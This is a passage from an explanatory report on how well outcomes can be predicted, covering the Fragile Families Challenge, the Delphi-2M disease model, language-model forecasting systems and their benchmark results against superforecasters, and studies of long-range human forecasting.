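The best of 160 teams reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller. For eviction, which happened to 6% of families in the training data, an R² of 0.05 would lower the Brier score from about 0.056 to 0.054.

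The best entries were only slightly better than a model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all tended to predict poorly for the same children, mostly those with unusually high or low outcomes.

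### Why the children's outcomes were hard to predict

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families about what the data had missed. They focused on grades and chose many children who had done much better or worse than the best model predicted.

Some of the prediction error was irreducible because it came from events after the last data were collected, when the children were nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella's grades fell. Charles usually did well at his online school, but for one term he worked alone in the basement and played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered.

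Other causes were already present by age nine, but the survey recorded them badly or not at all. Lola's elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in difficulty, but the survey had no question about this. Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. The lowest answer Hennessey could give was that they were "not very close", which she gave, so the model couldn't distinguish her from children with a merely distant parent.

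More questions could capture such details, but they would also make the model harder to fit. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived. An expert could reduce the list to 1,000 variables and allow only pairs of them to interact, but that would still leave 500,500 quantities to estimate from data on 2,121 children. Lundberg and colleagues call the resulting mistakes learning error. Data on more children would reduce it, but wouldn't reveal that Bella's father was going to die.

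The interviews can't show how much of the total error came from each source. People can also easily find a convincing cause for a surprising result once they know it, although the main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades beforehand.

Other kinds of data, such as essays, may be more informative. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Its results may not apply to pupils today, and a prediction can be as accurate as one based on genetic data or an expert's assessment and still be inaccurate.

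### Delphi-2M and disease

Disease looks more predictable. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adapts GPT-2 to medical histories. The model, Delphi-2M, treats each diagnosis like a word and uses the age at which it occurred, along with the person's sex and information about weight, smoking and drinking. It was trained on data from 402,799 people in UK Biobank, a long-running health study.

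From a person's history, Delphi-2M estimates a daily rate, λ, for death and for each of 1,256 diagnoses. If the rate stayed the same and nothing else happened first, the chance of a diagnosis within t days would be

1 − e^(−λt)

To simulate a future, the model draws the next event and its date from these rates, adds the event to the history and repeats. This is a rollout, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

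The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who gets a given disease than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. They compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model couldn't score well just by assigning higher risks to older people. The AUC averaged 0.76 across diseases, and 0.70 for predictions made ten years before diagnosis. Part of the short-range accuracy comes from cases where doctors were already close to a diagnosis.

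Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model to 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a later period of the British data. Much of what it had learned therefore applied to Danish records too.

The twenty-year results are weaker for individuals. Given people's histories up to age 60, the model simulated the rest of their lives. It correctly predicted 17% of diagnoses in the first year and less than 14% twenty years later. Predictions based only on age and sex got 12% to 13% right, so a person's medical history added about four or five percentage points at first and less than two by the end.

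The simulations did much better for groups, closely matching disease rates at ages 70 to 75, at least ten years after the simulation began. But the participants, though held out from training, had records from the same decades as the training data. The test on a later period lasted only two years, from July 2020 to July 2022, which was too short to show whether twenty years of changes in medicine would make the model less accurate.

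Delphi-2M also learned some features of how UK Biobank collected its data. People joined mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so nobody in the study had died young. Some participants lacked hospital records. The model predicted septicaemia, which hospitals usually diagnose, eight times as often for people who had other hospital records, partly because the diagnosis was more likely to appear in their data.

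### Why disease looks more predictable than grades or job loss

Age is a large part of the explanation. Rates of most of the diseases shown rise steeply in old age, and everyone's age in twenty years is known in advance. Age couldn't help with prediction in the Fragile Families Challenge, because all the children were about 15 when researchers measured the outcomes.

Many illnesses also develop slowly or have lasting effects. Diabetes can damage the eyes and nerves years later. In Delphi-2M, a cancer diagnosis raises the risk of death for years, though the effect of septicaemia on that risk soon disappears. A parent's job loss, by contrast, may depend on an employer's decision that no one could predict from the family's history.

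Delphi-2M also learned from data on about 190 times as many people as the teams that predicted grades, which would reduce learning error. The difference therefore can't be due to biology alone.

The scores also exaggerate the contrast, because AUC measures how well a model ranks people, while R² measures how close its predictions come to each person's outcome. Suppose that 5% of people get a disease, and that the model's risk scores follow bell curves of equal width for those who get it and those who don't. An AUC of 0.76 then corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, and an AUC of 0.70 to about 0.03. By that measure, the model loses half its predictive power over ten years and is then no better than the best predictions of eviction. The model can't predict which diseases most people will get, but it could still help a health service decide whom to screen first or estimate how many patients to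 expect.

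## Language models forecasting events weeks to months ahead

Many questions about the future, such as whether a particular government will fall, have no long numerical record to learn from. Forecasters answer them by combining the base rate of similar events with what they read in the news, a method researchers call judgmental forecasting. In 2026 the best systems built on language models caught up with the best human forecasters, or came very close, on questions that mostly resolve within a few months.

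### How a forecasting system works

A language model has no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, so developers build a system around it that does research before forecasting. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes one from the company Cassi AI. Someone could ask such a system, for example, whether a shop's main supplier will go bankrupt within 60 days.

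The system first writes sub-questions, such as how much the supplier owes and when it has to repay, and turns them into search queries. It retrieves recent pages and filters out irrelevant or outdated ones. Several language models (o3 and GPT-5 in the version described) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The start-up Mantic adds a step, which it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Its model doesn't give a probability for the deadline directly. It describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight. For example, it might see a 30% chance that the supplier is in serious trouble and has a 2% risk of failing each day, and a 70% chance that it is healthy and has a daily risk of 0.1%. The probability of bankruptcy within t days is then

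0.3(1 − e^(−0.02t)) + 0.7(1 − e^(−0.001t))

This gives 25% for 60 days and 35% for 120 days. Because both figures come from the same description, the system can't mistakenly give the later deadline a lower probability.

Language models can sometimes forecast well without an elaborate pipeline. xAI gave its model each question and some search tools, had it generate eight forecasts, and averaged them. In January 2026, this method tied with Cassi's system for second place on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters.

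Averaging works because of a simple identity. If several forecasts of the same event have an average of f̄, and o is the outcome, then

average Brier score of the forecasts = (f̄ − o)² + variance of the forecasts

Averaging several forecasts gives a lower (better) Brier score than the individual forecasts get on average, by an amount equal to the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two models give probabilities of 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while the averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625.

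Combining forecasts helps most when the models are accurate but disagree. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little, while Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace. Adding weak forecasters can make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which a team of the ten best bots (automated forecasters) nearly matched a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

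Some developers also recalibrate the final forecast, f, with a formula fitted to earlier forecasts whose outcomes are known:

ln[f′/(1 − f′)] = a + b ln[f/(1 − f)]

If a system has been overconfident, recalibration pulls its forecasts towards 50%. For example, multiplying a forecast's log-odds by 0.7 changes 90% to 82%. On Metaculus questions, this kind of recalibration lowered bots' Brier scores by about 0.016 on average. Cassi omits this step because it finds that current models are already well calibrated.

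According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes.

### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train a model to forecast by asking it about events that have already happened, but after its knowledge cutoff. Each forecast is a complete episode, and developers can reward it immediately because they already know the outcome, even if the event took months to unfold. The model can therefore learn to predict months ahead without the long episodes that made credit assignment so hard in Dota.

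Finding enough questions is difficult. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated them from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model rejected 60% of them, mostly because the article didn't clearly settle the answer, and then chose the best one from each article. Over 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer, so the researchers had the model rewrite them and discarded any that still did. This left 52,183 of the roughly 745,000 original questions.

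A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only the leaked answers.

Most of the questions ask for a name or a place. On a yes-or-no question, a model that reasons badly still has about a 50% chance of being right, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. For these open-ended questions, the model gives its best answer and a probability, q, that the answer is correct. Its score is

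1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If an answer has probability p of being right and the forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the score rewards honest forecasts, as the Brier score does.

But the score barely rewards attempting hard questions. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best expected score is p². At a 5% chance, that is 0.0025, compared with zero for not answering. Models trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added an extra point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward at a 5% chance to 0.0525. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved with no loss in the score. Models rewarded only for correct answers became badly overconfident.

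The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. They gave every model extracts from news articles published at least a month before the answer became known, which by itself improved accuracy by 9% to 18%. The trained model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times larger. It gave fewer correct answers than some of the larger models, so part of its advantage came from better calibration. Training also improved its forecasts on Metaculus questions, but a few larger models still did better.

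Questions written from news reports may be unusually easy. From the question "Who will be confirmed as prime minister by 17 July?", a model can infer that a vote is expected by then. News outlets also report some events late, so earlier articles may already contain the answer. Both problems affect all the models, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

Mantic applied similar training to GPT-OSS-120B itself, with about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the Brier score as the reward. It measured the results with a logarithmic score,

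100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. In terms of probability, the model typically gave the actual outcome 65% before training and 69% afterwards. Someone who answered every question with the base rate from the previous tournament would have typically given it 58%.

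Mantic's research and scenario tools improved forecasts more than training did. Without the tools, training added only about 3 points, and the trained model never matched an untrained model that had them.

Mantic's result is less certain because its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes its test, a tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The model could have learned from the training answers how some events of that spring and summer turned out. Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on events up to April 2025 and testing on later ones.

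### The record since October 2025

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Language models had already outperformed the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year.

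The benchmark then opened to systems with search and other tools, and by January 2026 the gap was 0.017. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. This was about four months earlier than the central projection.

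FutureEval, one of two other competitions that Metaculus runs, compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters chosen for their past accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the humans did.

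| FutureEval tournament | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

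The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which hundreds of people and bots forecast the same questions, about fifty each season. On 5 September 2026 a bot won for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. About two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

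The cup has so few questions that luck strongly affects who wins. The bot from Preseen, another forecasting company, came third in the spring but was about 40th partway through the summer. Only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again at that point. Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. However, its author no longer believes that language models can't compete with the best people, as he or she had argued a year earlier.

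### Lead times and kinds of question

These results concern forecasts made weeks or months ahead. The cup lasts about four months, and the questions in FutureEval's spring tournament opened between January and April and resolved by May.

ForecastBench questions cover a wider range of time horizons. In the round of 28 September 2025, one question was whether a swimmer would still hold a world record a month later, and another was whether expected inflation would be higher in a year. Prediction-market questions ranged from one about casualties in fighting between India and Pakistan, which resolved within days, to one about whether a person would walk on Mars by 2030.

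A forecast can be scored only once its outcome is known, so a new system's first scores come from short lead times. A system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it first submits forecasts, when only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts of data series have resolved. A preliminary leaderboard adds systems after about ten days, when a new system's position depends on forecasts made a week ahead. In July, 17 systems ranked above superforecasters on this preliminary leaderboard.

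Forecasters' accuracy at short range doesn't determine how quickly it declines at longer range. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A similar comparison between AI systems and superforecasters would need many questions at each lead time.

The tests also leave out conditional forecasts, such as how a shop's sales will change if it raises its prices. An agent needs these to plan because it has to compare the results of different actions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought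 the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

### The human baseline

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, where discussion makes them more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

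The age of the forecasts matters because the newest systems and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. The benchmark has to compare them indirectly, through other models that answered questions in between, so any error in its estimates of question difficulty carries over into the comparison. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The old baseline favours people in one respect. A reader of the October results pointed out that Bastani and colleagues had compared a single model's forecast with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Combining forecasts usually improves them, so a typical superforecaster would probably have scored worse than the group.

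Most of Good Judgment's complaint doesn't apply to FutureEval. Its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week, have three days for each question, and can see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots can't see. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in these tournaments as evidence for its view. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that most of the lead had disappeared.

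### Overlapping intervals and many entries

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure is about 15%, which might also occur if they were slightly worse but had answered too few questions for the difference to be detected. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and concludes that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

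FutureEval has the same limitation. In the spring tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have given actual outcomes anywhere from about 5% less probability than the professionals did to about 2% more.

The side with more entries also has more chances to win by luck. Companies can submit many versions of a system, and with hundreds of entries, the best score will probably overstate the skill of the system that achieved it. FutureEval deals with this by choosing its team of bots on one set of questions and comparing it with the professionals on another. The cup doesn't do this, so the AI systems' three places in the top five are more informative than the win.

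### Market prices

About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Entrants to the main leaderboard see the current market forecast for these questions, so a system can score well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price.

Dominus calculated in August 2026 how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. On the Brier Index, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so most of these models made their forecasts less accurate by departing from it.

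Dominus then tested whether any of 527 entries was more accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were significantly better, by 0.022 and 0.017 on the Brier score. About 90 entries scored close enough to the price that they may have been equally accurate, and chance alone would make about two of that many look significantly better.

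Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, the only expert human entry, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it had the best score on largely the same questions.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the models added almost no information to the market price, and the amount didn't increase with model size. Superforecasters added much more, but only one round of human forecasts was available.

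Failing to beat the market price is a less serious weakness than it sounds. On half of the market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so even an excellent forecaster had little room to improve on it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one explained a forecast by saying the market's 36% seemed about right. Data-series questions have no price to copy, and AI systems caught up with superforecasters on those in May 2026. AI systems may have an advantage on these questions, though, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

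Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions. The system matched the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market-based forecasts. About a week before the September 2025 decision, the system put the chance of a cut below 90% and the market's estimate was in the low 90s, while superforecasters stayed at 100% and were right. The central bank makes only about eight such decisions a year, so the test is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

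Trading results suggest that some systems beat market prices. FutureSearch's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi grew by 6% between June and September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. But people who lose money are less likely to publicise their results, so a few successes don't show how systems perform on average. A bot can also profit from speed, by checking hundreds of small markets each week for prices that nobody has corrected yet. That takes less foresight than beating a price set by many careful traders.

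### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten quotes them as especially confident that AI won't outperform teams of people using simple automated tools. They argue that most of the remaining error in these forecasts can't be eliminated and that people are already close to the limit.

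Parity is consistent with both this prediction and its opposite, because a system has to reach human performance whether it then levels off there or goes far beyond it. The bots' improvement from −1.25 to −0.26 between the spring and summer tournaments was far too small to show which is happening.

A small lead would take years to confirm. Both teams answered 99 questions in the spring tournament, which gave a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.6 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 tournaments of the same size. A lead as large as the professionals' in mid-2025 would be obvious after one tournament. Astral Codex Ten predicted in July 2026 that the direction would start to become clear within a year and the matter would be settled within two.

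Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about geopolitics, but the tournaments also include questions on company results, sport, oil prices and the weather. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. In July, Astral Codex Ten judged that the best bots forecast finance very slightly better than the best people, and everything else very slightly worse. An overall lead for AI could therefore come entirely from subjects that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim doesn't cover.

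Top human forecasters already rely on AI for research, and Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats his company's system like a professional colleague. If these tools keep improving, AI systems may never forecast much better than people who use them, even if they forecast much better than people working without AI. Whether that would confirm the prediction depends on what counts as a simple automated tool.

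The claim that people are near the limit of what the available information allows can be tested without waiting for AI to overtake them. If the professionals and the bots are equally accurate but often disagree, the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either, for the same mathematical reason that ensembles work. Neither group could then be at the limit, because if both were, their forecasts would be almost identical and averaging them would gain almost nothing.

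## What is known about forecasts more than a year ahead

Tournaments can show within months who forecasts better over weeks, but a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years to score. Language models are too new for any of their forecasts that far ahead to have been scored. Evidence about long lead times is therefore scarce, and nearly all of it comes from forecasts made by people.

### Old forecasts that nobody can score

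In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found collections of such forecasts going back to the 1960s but concluded that he could learn little from them.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but no level of accuracy was specified. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions.

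Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The two sources for the true figure differ substantially, and one covers only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and most forecasting exercises lack a reference forecast to measure skill against. Muehlhauser adds that most exercises had no plan for checking the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

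### Why distant questions can look easier

Forecasting websites avoid several of these problems because they record probabilities and outcomes. Surprisingly, PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead appeared more accurate than those made less than a year ahead, with average Brier scores of 0.140 and 0.162 respectively (lower is better).

The likely explanation is that questions about the more distant future are easier on average, which hides how much accuracy falls as lead time grows. A comparison by niplav of forecasts on the same question also suggested this.

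The PredictionBook data fit this explanation. Users gave more extreme probabilities to distant questions, as people do when they think the answer is fairly obvious. If all their probabilities had been exactly right, their scores would have averaged 0.118 on questions more than five years ahead and 0.138 on those less than a year ahead. That gap of 0.020 is almost as large as the actual gap of 0.022.

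Metaculus data can't show how far ahead people can predict, because the estimate depends too much on the type of curve fitted to the data. When niplav estimated the lead time at which forecasts on the same question become no better than chance, the average was about four years with one type of curve and 5 × 10²⁰ years, billions of times the age of the universe, with another. A better test would ask everyone about the same cases at the same fixed lead times.

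### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report a small study of this kind in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each group considered 20 countries, plus terrorists and other non-state groups as one further case. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022, the researchers could score all of these forecasts.

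They compared specialists, who had worked or published on the topic, with other highly educated forecasters. Specialists made up 4 of the 13 forecasters on nuclear weapons in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997. They made up 9 of the 34 forecasters on borders.

| Topic and lead time | Share that changed | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Always forecasting the share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
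| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score of a forecaster who knew what share of cases would change but not which ones. Nobody could have known that share in 1988 or 1997, so this is a demanding benchmark.

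Errors grew with lead time on both topics, about two and a half times faster on borders than on nuclear weapons. Some of this growth would occur even if forecasters' skill stayed the same, because more changes in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. Comparing their errors with the reference in the last column allows for this. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' errors were smaller than the reference's by about two thirds at ten years and half at 25. On borders, forecasters' errors were smaller by about a third at five and ten years but only an eighth at 25. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

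The specialists on nuclear weapons were better than the other forecasters at predicting which countries would declare nuclear weapons. Twenty-five years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to do so and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

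Specialists on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the engineering behind a bomb is well understood, whereas political scientists know much less about why borders change. A weapons programme also takes years and leaves signs. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare nuclear weapons and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

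### How much the 25-year study can show

Only those three countries changed status, so the specialists' success depends on very few events. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of case, survey year and lead time as separate evidence. But a country that tests a bomb within five years also counts as a yes at 10 and 25 years, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests. The specialists still had an advantage when the researchers counted only the three countries that tested weapons. A forecaster could do well on those three by giving every country a high probability, but the specialists also gave lower probabilities to countries that never declared weapons.

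A single event could have changed the ranking on another question. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year versions of the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. With only one outcome to observe, we can't tell which estimate of the risk was closer to the truth.

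The researchers also chose topics on which forecasters had a fair chance. They looked for things that change slowly but do sometimes change, and left out questions such as who will be the American president in 25 years. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, government policy and economic indicators, even over five years or less. The study therefore disproves the claim that long-range political forecasting never works, but it doesn't show how often such forecasting works.

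### Risks that add up over time

Long-range forecasters also have to work out how a risk accumulates. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and the risk is constant and independent between periods, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% risk each year compounds to a 63% risk over a century. If the risk stays constant, a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance of happening in the next five years should give it 19% over ten years and 41% over 25.

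People in the study raised their estimates as the lead time grew, but most of those who began at 10% or more raised them by less than this formula implies. The specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the formula. Tetlock and colleagues offer anchoring as one explanation, meaning people stay too close to their first number.

But a lower estimate isn't always a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a serious weapons programme and a 50% chance that it has none. If the programme exists, the risk of a test is 20% in each five-year period. The five-year forecast is 10%, as before, but the 25-year forecast is 34% instead of 41%, because years without a test are evidence that the risk is low.

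Tetlock and colleagues also extended their results beyond 25 years by fitting the curve

Brier score after t years = 1 / [1 + (t/α)^(−β)]

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, forecasts about borders become as bad as a constant forecast of 50% just after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still do better than that after 100. This says little about real forecasts a century ahead. The curve rests on only three lead times, and its formula forces the error towards 1 in the end, which would mean complete certainty in the wrong answer. A constant 50%, which scores 0.25, is also too easy to beat here. Even at 25 years, always forecasting no change to borders scored 0.23.

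### Superforecasters at 300 days and at three years

Superforecasters have a much larger record than the specialists in the 25-year study, but mostly over shorter periods. Muehlhauser reports that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified superforecasters, were for one to six months ahead.

The superforecasters' results at 300 days, which matched those of ordinary forecasters at 60, come from that programme. Luck probably doesn't explain them, because if it did, the best performers of one year should have fallen back towards the average in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row.

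Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares superforecasters with users of the company's public website. Just before a question resolved, the public users' average error was about the same as the superforecasters' had been 30 days earlier. Thirty days before resolution, the public users' average error was larger than the superforecasters' at any point up to 300 days ahead. The company was analyzing a service it sells, though its results are in the same direction as the academic study's, and neither analysis covers forecasts made a full year ahead.

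The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides evidence on forecasts up to about three years ahead. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

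Forecasters with strong records in short-range tournaments remained more accurate than the public at up to three years ahead, but they were no more accurate than subject experts. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress and overestimated how fast climate technology would improve.

### AI systems beyond a year

ForecastBench could eventually give AI systems a similar record. Karger and colleagues designed it around a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are not yet known. Its data-series questions run from a week to ten years ahead, so researchers will be able to measure how accuracy falls with lead time.

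Few of the long forecasts have come due. The superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, so researchers could score the one-year forecasts in July 2025 but can't score the three-year ones until July 2027 or the ten-year ones until July 2034. The only AI systems that answered the same questions in that round were from mid-2024 and are now long outdated. Systems with search tools joined after October 2025, so none of their one-year forecasts of data series had been scored when the best of these systems matched superforecasters in July 2026.

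Short-range forecasts will dominate a system's score for years. Suppose a system submits forecasts once a month, starting today, with the same number of questions at each lead time. A year from now, researchers will be able to score 12 sets of forecasts at a lead time of 7 days, 12 at 30 days, 10 at 90 days, 7 at 180 days and one at a year. The one-year forecasts will make up about 2% of the total, so an average over all the forecasts could hide a large weakness at long range.

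A forecaster at the start-up Mantic thinks that people still forecast better than AI systems on questions that take years to resolve. Nobody has tested this, and there are plausible arguments on both sides. AI systems can read hundreds of recent articles in minutes, but recent news is less useful for forecasting an event in 2036. Long-range forecasts may depend more on judging which present conditions will last, and people may be better at that.

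The specialists who did well over 25 years may not have needed much subtle judgement. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answers to a few questions could reproduce the specialists' forecasts. These questions are whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether sanctions and aid could change its mind. An AI system could ask them about every country and combine the answers consistently. It would still have to answer each one correctly, and the way of combining answers that predicted well between 1997 and 2022 may not do so in the next 25 years.

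People already use AI systems for forecasts that nobody can check yet. Astral Codex Ten put a question about 2040 to a system from FutureSearch. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement makes it less likely that one of them made a careless mistake. It is much weaker evidence that the figure is right, because all three may have used the same base rates and assumptions about the next 14 years.

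### Forecasts of AI progress

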